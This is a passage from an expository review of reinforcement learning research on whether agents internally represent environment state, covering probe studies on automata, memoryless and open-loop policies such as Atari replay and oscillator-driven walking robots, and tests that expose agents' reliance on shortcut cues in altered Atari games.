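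The result does not depend much on the probe. A small nonlinear network still failed on 103 of the 106 automata, so most of the failures were not due only to the probe being linear. Lowering the cut-off for recovery from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced the number of failures to 86, and raising it to 0.7 increased the number to 116. However, an agent counted as a failure can still have a good deal of information about the state, as one with a recovery of 0.45 does.

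Allchin also considered whether the probe was being tested on distinctions that made no difference to play. Merging states with the same value and the same best actions at every point in an episode did not change the result for any automaton.

### Why counting is hard to learn from reward

Permutation automata failed 83 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the others. Allchin suggests that the difference comes from how reward trains early actions. In parity, a single random symbol later in the episode makes even and odd equally likely, so the result carries no information about whether an earlier action was good unless the agent responds to the later symbols.

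More generally, for an agent whose later actions ignore later symbols, the average training signal for an action with $s$ steps still to come is at most proportional to

$$\bigl(c + (1-c)\,\sigma\bigr)^s,$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much of the difference between states survives one random symbol. For parity, $\sigma$ is 0, so with $c = 0.5$ and ten steps to come the factor is about one in a thousand. For the five-state remainder task, $\sigma$ is 0.81 and the factor is 0.37. Allchin presents this as a possible mechanism near the start of training. It does not make learning impossible, since PPO made some progress on parity, and it does not explain the 20 failures among the other automata.

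Allchin deliberately included many automata of a hard type that makes up only about 1 percent of random ones, so the failure rate of 106 in 153 is not typical of automata in general. Some practical tasks have the hard structure, such as the checksum of a product barcode, an automaton with 20 states and ten symbols. On the barcode task, the agents' reward fell 82 percent short of the optimum, and the probe's lead was three points. But simplified automata extracted from seven records of real procedures, such as loan applications and hospital billing, were all of the easier type, and agents learned every one.

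All of this work comes from a single author and uses small automata and mostly one type of network. The comparison of A2C with PPO also shows how much the outcome depends on the algorithm and the amount of training. A stronger learner might recover the state on many of the 106 automata, but the experiment does not rule out that it would also find more shortcuts.

Allchin computed the best reward available to agents that remember only the most recent symbols in a seven-state remainder task, where episodes last eight steps and the agent controls 80 percent of them. Agents that remember one symbol can earn 71 percent of the optimal reward, and those that remember four can earn 96 percent. Short episodes may therefore allow shortcuts, so a high score in one is weak evidence that the agent keeps a running count.

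### Readable state and poor play

In 21 of the 153 tasks, the probe recovered the state but the agents still played poorly. In an extreme example from Allchin's hand-built tasks, the agent wins if the last four symbols are 1000. The probe beat the majority guess by 62 points, yet the agent earned only 0.41 of the optimal reward.

The agent doesn't need the hidden state to act optimally in this task. It should choose 1 with four steps left and 0 after that, and the number of steps left is one of its inputs. If a random symbol spoils the sequence, the episode is lost whatever the agent does. Each of the four symbols is right with probability 0.75, so this policy wins 0.75⁴ ≈ 32 percent of episodes, the highest rate possible. The agents' mistake was using the step count poorly, which better knowledge of the hidden state would not have corrected.

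The example also shows a limit of the merging check. The check keeps "on track for 1000" and "already lost" apart because they have different values, even though the same action is optimal in both. The two high-scoring exceptions and some of the 106 failures could also involve distinctions that a good policy can ignore.

Allchin also ran the editing test that nobody had run on the Atari agents. The test shifts the memory vector towards a different state and checks whether the agent's preferred symbol changes to the one that suits that state. In seven agents that had also learned to predict the state, it did so in 32 to 68 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 21 percent for shifts of the same size in random directions. In five agents trained on reward alone, on a task where the last three symbols had to be 101, the edit worked in 4 to 47 percent of cases, and in two of them it did no better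 than a random shift. Following the clock is also optimal in that task, so an agent had little to gain from using the state.

Allchin also tried the seven-state, eight-step task on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. A probe could read the state fairly well even before the model had trained on the task. Five of six training runs reached roughly optimal reward, but in four of those the reward later collapsed to below that of random play. One collapsed model earned 6 percent of the optimal reward, yet the probe identified the state correctly 78 percent of the time, compared with about 14 to 20 percent by chance.

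An accurate belief state can still be a poor input for choosing actions. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compares ways of compressing a belief state into features on eight tasks, keeping the learning algorithm and policy network fixed. Agents did not always perform well with encodings from which the belief could be reconstructed accurately. Training an encoder for the task often helped, but it could hurt performance if the encoder discarded the uncertainty that an agent uses to decide when to gather more information.

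### How much of the belief an agent's memory contains

Allchin's agents could in principle work out the state for certain from the symbols, but in many partially observed tasks even a perfect observer can have only a belief state. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) measured how much information recurrent networks' memories contained about the correct belief. They used a neural network to estimate mutual information, so the estimate could include information that wasn't linearly readable.

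One of their tasks is a T-shaped maze. At the start, the agent sees a sign showing whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end. It then walks 50 steps along a corridor of identical-looking squares and turns at the junction. The maze has 102 possible states (51 positions and two locations for the treasure), so complete knowledge of the state amounts to $\log_2 102 = 6.67$ bits. The memories of the best agents contained about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return.

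However, a good policy needs only one bit, because the agent can walk until it sees the junction and then turn as the sign indicated. The networks contained more because Lambrechts and colleagues had trained them to estimate the value of each action, which depends on the agent's position. With a discount of 0.98 per step and a treasure worth 4 points, that value is about 1.5 at the start and 4 at the junction. The 5-bit threshold is therefore a result of this training method rather than a requirement of the maze.

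Across five types of recurrent network and five versions of their tasks, the correlation between return and information about the belief ranged from 0.53 to 0.82. These figures pool measurements from throughout training, and both quantities tend to rise as a network learns, so part of the correlation could reflect training progress.

The results for irrelevant variables bear more directly on the Atari puzzle. Lambrechts and colleagues added one or four variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the task, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. During training, most networks' memories gained information about the relevant variables and lost information about the irrelevant ones. Both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal, but the loss was only partial. With four irrelevant variables in the maze, a GRU's memory still contained more information about them than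 about the maze itself, because there was much more to know about them. One type of network lost none of the irrelevant information, and it also failed to learn the harder version of the task.

A network's size affects how much of the belief it keeps. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) trained recurrent networks to predict rewards in tasks taken from experiments on mice. An odour signals that a reward is likely to arrive within about three seconds, and 25 hidden states represent how long the animal has been waiting and for what. In networks with 50 units, a linear readout explained 61 percent of the variance of the correct beliefs in one task and 67 percent in a harder one, compared with 38 and 41 percent before training. Networks with only two units also learned to predict reward accurately, but their memories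 resembled the beliefs much less. None of these networks chose actions, so the results don't show how much of the belief an agent would need for control.

Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, propose that an agent controlling a physical system may only need to remember how much the expected future cost would change if each part of the state were slightly different, rather than its full belief about the state. The best action depends on this part of the belief. But on a task where the researchers could compute these quantities, most agents trained only on reward did not encode them beyond what a linear readout of the state already provided.

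### Memory that training did not build

An agent may also succeed with an untrained memory. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, froze the recurrent part of their agents at its random starting weights and trained only the layers around it. In one task, the agent sees a single bit, waits and then reports it. Agents with the better of two frozen designs recalled the bit perfectly after a wait of 256 steps, while agents with the trained version of that design did so after 512. Over 18 other tasks, many of which required memory, the same frozen design scored 0.464 on average and its trained version 0.458. The other frozen design reached 89 percent of its trained version's score.

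Features no more informative than an untrained network's can therefore be good enough, as they were for Norton's Pong agents. Counting may be an exception. A random network can keep traces of earlier symbols, but parity requires combining all of them correctly. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed several counting tasks. Those agents learned with A2C, however, which also failed on Allchin's parity task, so the learning algorithm may explain the failures.

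*CORA* (Penzkofer, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) compares two memory designs on a task that depends on one hidden fact. In a small grid world, the agent has to find a ball or a key, walk down a corridor and pick the matching object at the end. An agent without memory gets a return of about 50 percent. The CORA agent, whose memory follows a fixed mathematical rule, got 95.7 percent, and agents based on Mamba2, a trained recurrent network, got 76.0 percent. A linear probe identified the original object from memory 98.8 percent of the time for CORA and 79.3 percent for Mamba2, compared with 51.6 percent for always guessing the more common object. (One sentence in the paper gives 80.2 percent for the Mamba2 probe, but the results table and the abstract support 79.3 percent.)

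In both cases the return is about three points below the probe accuracy, as we would expect if an agent picks correctly when it remembers the object and loses a little reward for the time it takes. But the comparison covers only five agents of each type, the two designs also process the screen differently, and the Mamba2 agents were still improving when training stopped. The probe was also applied to the memory at the end of the episode, when it might have contained the object the agent had just chosen. That alone would give the probe a high score if the agent usually chooses correctly. Probing the memory halfway down the corridor would avoid this problem.

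## Policies without memory and policies without sensors

A probe can miss information that a network holds, so a low probe score always leaves some doubt about whether the information is absent. There is less doubt about what a policy lacks when it is built without memory or without sensors. If such a policy does a task well, the task does not require what the policy lacks, even if every trained network has it.

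### Two rooms that look alike

Suppose a robot is equally likely to start in either of two rooms that look the same to its camera. At each step it goes left or right, and if it hits a wall it stays where it is. In the first version of its job, it has to reach a charger to the right of both rooms. In the second, the charger is between the rooms. In the third, the rooms are next to each other and the robot carries parcels between them, earning £1 for each crossing and losing £1 each time it hits a wall.

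The table gives the average number of steps to the charger, or the robot's income per step after the first.

| Policy | Charger to the right of both rooms | Charger between the rooms | Parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go right | 1.5 steps | Never arrives from the right-hand room | −£1 |
| Toss a coin | 5 steps | 2 steps | £0 |
| Alternate right and left | Never arrives from the left-hand room | 1.5 steps | +£1 |
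| Know the room and choose accordingly | 1.5 steps | 1 step | +£1 |

When the charger is to the right of both rooms, a robot that always goes right does as well as one that knows which room it is in. It doesn't need its camera to do this.

When the charger is between the two rooms, the robot needs to take opposite actions in them. A reactive policy that always takes the same action for a given image goes the wrong way in one room and never leaves it. Choosing actions at random gets the robot out, but alternating actions is faster, and knowing which room it is in is faster still.

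In the parcel job, a robot that moves at random hits walls as often as it crosses, so it needs memory to make any money. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan used a task with this structure in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994) to show how much an agent can lose without memory. If each step of delay multiplies a payment by 0.9, a robot that knows the room earns £10 in total. Alternating directions earns at least £8, tossing a coin earns nothing on average, and always going the same way loses at least £8. These gaps grow in proportion to the payments, so there is no limit to what an agent can lose by confusing just two states.

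The best random policy may choose one action more often than another. In a toy task from *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024), three states look the same to the agent, and the best policy with fixed probabilities chooses one action about 39 percent of the time and the other about 61 percent. It does better than always choosing the same action.

### How far reactive policies get

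Singh and colleagues designed their example to be bad for reactive policies, so it is weak evidence about ordinary tasks. Michael Littman tested a more neutral example in 1994. An agent has to reach a goal in a 9-by-6 grid with some obstacles, but it sees only the eight squares around it. There are 46 starting squares and only 30 different views, so some squares look alike. The best reactive policy takes a total of 416 steps to reach the goal from all 46 squares, compared with 404 for an agent that knows its position.

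One of the detours starts at a square beside an obstacle. To the agent, this square looks the same as one four steps below the goal, because both have three blocked squares on the right. The policy goes up from both, which is correct below the goal but takes the agent out of its way beside the obstacle.

Littman found this policy with a computationally intensive search that was guaranteed to find the best one. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, cite Littman's proof that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method. But particular cases can be easy. Loch and Singh (1998), in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, used trial and error to find a policy that also takes 416 steps. Their algorithm, Sarsa(λ), credits a reward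 to a whole run of recent actions, not just the last one. This helps when states look alike, because the eventual result can be clear even when the next observation is ambiguous.

Loch and Singh tried the same algorithm on three other tasks from earlier research:

| Task and measure | Reactive policy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Littman's grid, total steps (fewer is better) | 416 | 404 for an agent that knows its position |
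| Office with 89 states, share of trials reaching the goal | 77% | 58.6% for the best earlier method |
| Small grid with a penalty square, reward per step | 0.024 | 0.1124 with one earlier observation |
| Supply shuttle, reward per step | 1.02 | 1.804 with two earlier observations |

In the office task, the agent's sensors are right only 70 percent of the time, yet the reactive policy reached the goal more often than earlier policies that planned with a belief state. Those earlier planners used approximations. A perfect planner with a belief state could not have done worse than a reactive policy, so the result does not mean that using beliefs lowered the success rate.

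Memory clearly helped in the other two tasks. In the small grid, the agent observes only whether there is a wall to its left or right. A square next to the penalty looks the same as two others, including the top left corner. The safe move next to the penalty is north, so the reactive policy also goes north in the corner, where it keeps hitting the wall until a random slip moves it out. In the shuttle task, the agent must reverse into a dock and is penalized for hitting the station while moving forward. The best reactive policy never moves forward. Remembering two earlier observations raised the agent's reward to within 1 percent of the best belief-state planner's.

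Memoryless policies do reasonably well on a wider range of tasks too. Van Zuijlen and Antunes report that memoryless policies came within 20 percent of the best possible value on 60 percent of the problems in a large benchmark by Cohen and Parmentier.

*The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which an agent wants to reach a cookie, but a force pulls it down on 90 percent of its attempts to move up. Pressing a button turns the force off. The best plan is to press the button and then go to the cookie, but the agent cannot observe whether the force is on, so no reactive policy can carry out this plan perfectly. Toro Icarte and colleagues then gave the agent one bit of memory that it could write to at each step and read as part of its next observation, which is enough for a reactive policy to be optimal. Two standard learning algorithms still failed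 to use the bit reliably, although they did well with a memory that could store only the agent's actual observations.

### Catching a ball by watching an angle

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others argue that someone running to catch a high ball doesn't need a model of its flight, because a simple rule, the gaze heuristic, is enough. The catcher looks at the ball and runs at whatever speed keeps the angle of gaze constant. In an older version, which Seville Chapman proposed in 1968, the catcher keeps the tangent of the angle rising at a steady rate.

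Let $h$ be the height of the ball above the catcher's eyes and $d$ the horizontal distance between them. The tangent of the gaze angle $\alpha$ is $h/d$. If the catcher runs so that the tangent equals $ct$, where $t$ is the time since the ball left the bat and $c$ is any constant, then

$$d = \frac{h}{\tan\alpha} = \frac{h}{ct}.$$

When the ball comes down to eye level, $h$ is zero, so $d$ is zero too and the catcher is in the right place. The catcher does not need to know the ball's speed, the strength of gravity or where the ball will land. If the tangent starts to rise faster, the ball will pass overhead and the catcher should run back. If the tangent starts to rise more slowly, the ball will fall short and the catcher should run forward.

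To tell whether the tangent is rising steadily, the catcher has to perceive motion directly or remember where the ball was a moment ago, so the rule is not quite memoryless. But this requires much less than modeling the ball's flight.

Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, examined when such rules are optimal. They simulated a catcher with realistic limits. It runs more slowly backwards than forwards, and it sees the ball less accurately away from the centre of its gaze. The catcher keeps a belief state about the ball and itself, plans the rest of the run, takes one step and plans again. Its plans balance the chance of a catch against uncertainty and effort. The researchers did not program it to follow a gaze rule.

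In one test, the ball flew 15 metres in three seconds and the catcher started about six metres from where it would land. Consistent with the heuristics, the tangent of the simulated catcher's gaze angle rose steadily, and its horizontal direction to the ball stayed within a margin of five degrees. Both patterns held when Belousov and colleagues doubled all the distances. The planner was only approximately optimal, since it assumed that future observations would be the most likely ones.

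The heuristics failed when the ball flew over the catcher's head and running backwards was too slow. The catcher then turned away from the ball, sprinted, and turned round again near the landing point. With its back to the ball, it had to rely on prediction. Belousov and colleagues also varied the catcher's reaction time and how predictable the ball's flight was. The catcher ran straight to the expected landing point when its reactions were slow and the ball was predictable, but turned round several times to look when the ball was less predictable. It missed when its reactions were slow and the ball was hard to predict.

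An outfielder who has time to keep watching the ball can therefore do nearly as well as an optimal planner without predicting where it will land. But the outfielder's path does not show that there is no model, because the simulated catcher also followed the heuristics closely while planning with a belief state.

### Tasks that memory can improve

A task designed to test memory may turn out not to need any. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore look for tasks that are memory-improvable. In these tasks, agents that receive more information about the state perform better than agents that receive less, when other factors are roughly equal. For example, in one version of Battleship, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit a ship, and in another it sees all its earlier hits and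 misses. The difference in performance between the two is what an agent could gain by remembering its shots.

Many earlier tests of memory used simulated walking robots and hid either the positions or the velocities of their parts. Tao and colleagues compared reactive agents that received the full state with recurrent agents that received only part of it, using 30 runs of each. The recurrent agents did better more often than not, despite receiving less of the state. For example, they did better on the Ant and Walker robots when they received only positions.

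The two groups of agents differed in their type of network as well as in their information, so we can't conclude from comparing them that walking robots don't need the missing half of the state. Tao and colleagues point to the network as a large influence on performance. For two of the tasks, Walker and HalfCheetah with only velocities visible, they also trained recurrent agents on the full state. These agents did better than recurrent agents that received only velocities, so the extra information was useful.

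Tao and colleagues name several other confounds. In a maze task, agents generally did better when they trained on 256 copies of the environment at once instead of 64, with the same total experience. On Walker with only velocities, wider networks did better, though each increase in width helped less than the last. Learning settings such as the step size matter too. Tao and colleagues also mention input format and network normalisation, but did not test them.

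When agents with more information perform no better than agents with less, the task may not need memory, or the agents may have been too poorly trained to benefit from the extra information. Comparing trained agents is not enough to tell which explanation is right. A policy that does well without access to the information is better evidence that the task doesn't require it.

### Replaying an Atari game

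Some policies use no observations. The original Atari console had no source of randomness, and its emulator starts each game in the same state. In almost all games, the same sequence of joystick moves therefore leads to the same result, so an agent can score points by memorising a good sequence.

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested the Brute, an algorithm that exploits determinism. As it plays, it stores every history in a tree, along with what followed each action and how many points it earned. It works backwards through the tree to find the value of each action. It usually follows the best path found so far, but occasionally takes a random action in case there is a better one. The tree includes observations, but they make no difference in a deterministic game, where the moves so far already determine what is on the screen. The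 best path is in effect a fixed list of moves, which is an open-loop policy.

Machado and colleagues then made the game slightly unpredictable with "sticky actions". At each time step, the emulator had a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. They trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames with and without sticky actions, and averaged the scores from the last 100 games of training.

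| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic games, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders, and much lower in the other three. In an earlier comparison that used a different scoring method, the Brute outscored the best learning algorithm of the time in 45 of 55 games.

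Sticky actions reduced the Brute's score by at least 62 percent in every game, and by 96 percent in Asterix. DQN's score never fell by more than 11 percent. If a plan contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all of them take effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. The Brute had all of training to adapt, but it almost never returned to a history it had stored, so its tree was of little use. DQN chose its moves from the screen, so it could respond to whatever had just happened.

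Randomising only the start of the game is a weaker test. Some researchers begin each game with a random number of idle moves, but the game is deterministic after that, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well. A high score on this test does not show that an agent needs to see the screen.

### Walking to a rhythm

Atari games without randomness are an artificial case, and one might expect a walking robot to need sensors. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, built a policy that moves each joint back and forth in a fixed rhythm. The target position of joint $i$ at time $t$ is

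$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin\bigl(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i\bigr) + b_i.$$

Here $a_i$ sets how far the joint swings, $b_i$ is the middle of the swing, and $\varphi_i$ sets its timing relative to the other joints. The phase $\theta_i$ advances with time, at one speed while the sine is positive and at another otherwise, so a leg can swing forward faster or slower than it pushes back. All the joints share these two speeds. The formula does not depend on the robot's state, so a computer could work out every target before the robot starts to move.

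A search algorithm called CMA-ES chose the numbers in each policy. It tests sets of numbers, measures the reward each set earns over a whole run, and shifts its next candidates towards the better ones. The finished policies have about a dozen numbers on average. PPO's networks have 800 times as many, and the networks of SAC, which learns from stored experience, have 27,000 times as many.

The table shows the average reward after a million steps of training on five simulated robots:

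| Robot | Oscillators | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 796 | 4,514 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 334 | 240 |
| Walker | 1,508 | 1,817 | 3,192 |

The oscillators did better than PPO on three robots and worse on two. The published PPO results for Hopper and Walker are identical, including the margin of error, so one of them may be a copying mistake. SAC scored 2 to 4.5 times as high as the oscillators on every robot except Swimmer. Tripling the oscillators' search budget narrowed the gap, but SAC stayed ahead on the same four robots.

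Swimmer has only two joints and needs very little control. Raffin and colleagues published a minimal program for it in which both joints swing 0.62 times a second, with one lagging behind the other by 5 percent of a cycle. When they removed the lag, the average reward fell from 356 to below zero.

Raffin and colleagues also added noise to a single sensor, which quickly made SAC perform worse but had no effect on the oscillators. When they added the noise during training, SAC learned to ignore that sensor, so it was apparently not essential. Random pushes to the robot did affect the oscillators, which cannot sense that it is off balance.

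The last test used a real four-legged robot about the size of a cat, with springs in its joints. Both policies had learned to move forward as fast as possible in a simulator, where SAC reached 0.81 metres per second and the oscillators 0.55. On the real robot, the oscillators reached 0.36 metres per second, the fastest walk recorded for that machine, while SAC reached only 0.04. SAC had learned to send rapidly changing commands that worked in the simulator but made the real robot jerk. The result shows that this robot can walk with a policy that uses no sensors. It does not show that sensors are a handicap on real robots, because Raffin and colleagues deliberately left out the usual remedies for differences between simulator and robot, such as varying the simulator during training.

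The robots were not entirely without feedback. In the simulations, a small controller turned each target position into a force, using the joint's actual position $q$ and speed $\dot q$:

$$\text{force} = k_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - k_d\,\dot q.$$

Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment because real robots usually come with something similar. They suspect that more oscillators could replace it, since the forces it produced looked periodic, but they did not try this. Their result therefore applies to policies that choose where the joints should go, and does not show whether the simulated robots could walk with no feedback at all.

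### Where else the model might be

Someone who believes that every good controller contains a model can reply that these controllers have one too, perhaps in the search that produced the policy, in the body, or in the clock.

The reply about the search is literally true of the Brute, because the tree it builds while learning is a world model of the part of the game it has explored. But someone could save the best sequence of moves, delete the tree, and get the same score by replaying the moves in a deterministic emulator. The reply therefore supports a claim about how good controllers are made, similar to Conant and Ashby's advice to designers, but not the encoding claim, which is about what a competent agent's features contain. Not every search needs such a model. CMA-ES used only the total reward from each run and did not predict the next state. For the real robot, though, the search took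 place in a simulator, a model that people had written beforehand.

Raffin and colleagues suggest that simple rhythms are enough for walking because they exploit the way a robot's body naturally moves. The oscillators' parameters suit a particular body, so they carry some information about it, but they stay fixed throughout a run and so cannot encode the robot's current state. If we count the body and the joint controllers as part of the agent, an observer may be able to describe the whole as having consistent beliefs about the ground. This supports the interpretive claim, but the claim does not depend on it, because the theorem that Virgo and colleagues proved already allows trivial models.

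The line between an agent and its environment is partly a matter of choice. Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, shows that any agent with memory can be redescribed as a reactive agent in a larger world that includes the memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues did this in practice by putting one bit of memory outside the agent. A claim about what is inside an agent is therefore testable only if its defenders say where the agent ends before they look at a counterexample.

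A policy that ignores its sensors can still track the environment's state by keeping time. The robot that carries parcels by alternating right and left never uses its camera. After its first step, if its last move was to the right, it must be in the right-hand room, because it either crossed into that room or was already there and hit the wall. Its memory of the last move is therefore a perfect state representation. Singh and colleagues did not count such a policy as memoryless, because it has to remember how much time has passed. In a deterministic Atari game, the list of moves and the current step number determine the state. The phase of an oscillator probably also roughly indicates where a robot's leg is, although Raffin and colleagues did not test this with a probe.

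With a clock, the encoding claim therefore still holds if "carry" means only that the information is present. These policies also do not contradict Nayebi's theorem, because the clock distinguishes moments that look the same but require different moves. However, this is a weak form of encoding. Someone could work out the ball's position at step 500 only if they had the list of moves and knew how the game responds to them, and a linear probe given only the step number would usually recover little.

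The clock also stops being informative after an unexpected event, such as a sticky action or a push, because it continues as before while the game or the robot is in a different state. In Allchin's parity task and the other permutation automata, random symbols can change the state on about half the steps, so no clock can track it. An agent in these tasks needs observations and the memory to combine them.

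None of these replies affects the extraction claim. Neither a list of joystick moves nor a set of oscillators takes a goal as input, so the theorem of Richens and colleagues does not apply to them. Raffin and colleagues accept that open-loop control does not completely solve walking, and that a robot needs feedback to recover from disturbances or follow a desired goal.

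## Changing the game to expose shortcuts

Sticky actions exposed the Brute's reliance on memorised moves, and the same approach works for other suspected weaknesses. An experimenter takes a task that an agent has mastered, changes one feature, and lets the agent play again without further training. If the score collapses, the agent's success depended on that feature in some way. The altered task must still be solvable and ideally no harder than the original, because a lower score is expected in a harder game.

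The score on the original game can't replace a test on a changed version. If two things always move together in training, a policy earns the same reward whichever one it responds to. Finding out which one the agent uses requires a change that separates them.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The computer opponent in Pong moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse and colleagues recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames while a random agent played for 100,000 frames, and found a correlation of 0.996. If the ball is equally likely to be at any height in a 156-pixel court, its height can be predicted from the opponent's paddle alone with a typical error of 4 pixels. The agent's own paddle is 16 pixels tall, so keeping it level with the opponent's would return most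 balls.

Delfosse and colleagues found this shortcut using an agent whose decisions they could read. The agent received a list of on-screen objects and their positions instead of an image, and it computed relations such as the vertical distance between two objects. A decision tree then chose the action. In Pong, the tree relied on the distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball, although its input included the ball's coordinates. The researchers suggest that the paddle was the more reliable signal because the ball flickers in the game.

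The researchers then made the opponent invisible. It still played as before, so nothing important changed for a player who watches the ball. In ordinary games, the object-based agents had averaged 17.2 points and agents with a standard image network had averaged 16.4. Both now fell to about −21, the level of random play. DQN agents failed in the same way.

Agents can play well without seeing the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, which averaged 17.5 points and could also play against the invisible opponent.

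The perfect Pong player from the 2019 probe study may have used the same cue, but that would not explain why a linear probe could read so little from its features. The opponent's paddle was one of the four categories in that study's average, so if the probe could have read the paddle's exact vertical position, the average score would have been about 0.25 or more instead of 0.09.

### What attention maps miss

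Attention maps had not revealed the shortcut. These maps, also called saliency or importance maps, mark the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. For the Pong agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a good player would also watch. But the maps don't show how a network uses that information. An agent that positions its paddle by the opponent's and uses the ball only for small corrections could produce much the same map as an agent that does the reverse.

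Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, obtained a stranger map from a Pong agent that won over 95 percent of its games. They blurred a small patch of the current frame around pixel $(i,j)$ and measured how much the agent's preferences among actions changed:

$$S(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(I_{1:t}) - \pi(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2.$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the blur in the latest frame, and $\pi$ gives the agent's preferences. As the ball approached, blurring the agent's own paddle had a large effect, but blurring anything else, even the ball, made little difference. After the agent hit a shot the opponent could not return, the map centred entirely on the ball.

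Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting a predictable game with a precise series of actions, which would make it close to an open-loop policy. But the agent had a memory, and the test blurred only the latest frame. If the memory already held the ball's position and direction, one blurred frame would hardly matter, so the map doesn't show that the agent lacked information about the ball. When the researchers weakened the memory by 1 percent, the agent's preferences changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. This would fit an agent that remembers the ball's path, but they point out that the agent might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

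Maps can reveal a shortcut that occupies its own part of the screen. In another experiment, the same researchers added pixels at the top of each frame that indicated which action an expert agent would take, and trained new agents to copy the expert. Control agents saw random pixels there. The two kinds of agent played indistinguishably, but the maps showed that only the agents given the expert's actions relied on the added pixels. Thirty-one students watched one agent of each kind play Breakout. Before seeing the maps, 35.5 percent judged the control agent to be more robust, and afterward 58.1 percent did. Pong is a harder case because its shortcut is an object that any player might reasonably watch.

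In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) cite a finding that researchers had experimentally verified only 7 percent of their interpretations of such maps, and so combine their own maps with changes to the game. They trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms, using the same network design for all. By the end of training, the bricks received about 60 percent of the attention in agents trained with DQN or QR-DQN, a relative of DQN that predicts a range of possible future rewards, compared with about 20 percent in agents trained with A2C or PPO.

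When the bricks changed colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the others were almost unaffected. As a control, Beylier and colleagues recoloured the score display and a wall, which altered a similar number of pixels but harmed none of the agents. The number of altered pixels alone therefore does not explain the failures.

### Easier games, lower scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind on many more games. Their software, HackAtari, overwrites bytes of the console's memory while a game runs. For example, it makes the opponent in Pong "lazy" by holding its paddle still whenever the ball is flying towards the agent. The paddle remains visible, but its height no longer follows the ball's during that part of the rally.

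The researchers took agents trained on the original games with six algorithms and tested them on 32 variants of 17 games. The text gives 30 variants in one place, but the full list has 32. For 15 of the games, they also recruited people online, who practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game for 15 minutes and one variant for another 15. They analysed data from 128 of the 160 participants, although one passage gives 134 instead of 128.

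The table shows some of the average scores, before and after each change:

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Boxing, player turned red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball turned red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved by 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
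| Kangaroo, dangers removed | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

IMPALA, an actor-critic algorithm designed for training on many machines at once, held up best of the six. Even so, its agents lost more than half of their performance in 10 of the 15 games. Averaged over all the variants, they still scored above human level. This is possible because human level here means the scores of professional testers on the original games, and IMPALA started far above those scores in some games. In Space Invaders, it lost more than 3,000 points and still scored about five times the testers' 1,669.

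The human results also need care. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues measured how much each player's performance changed relative to its starting point:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{\lvert M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}} \rvert}.$$

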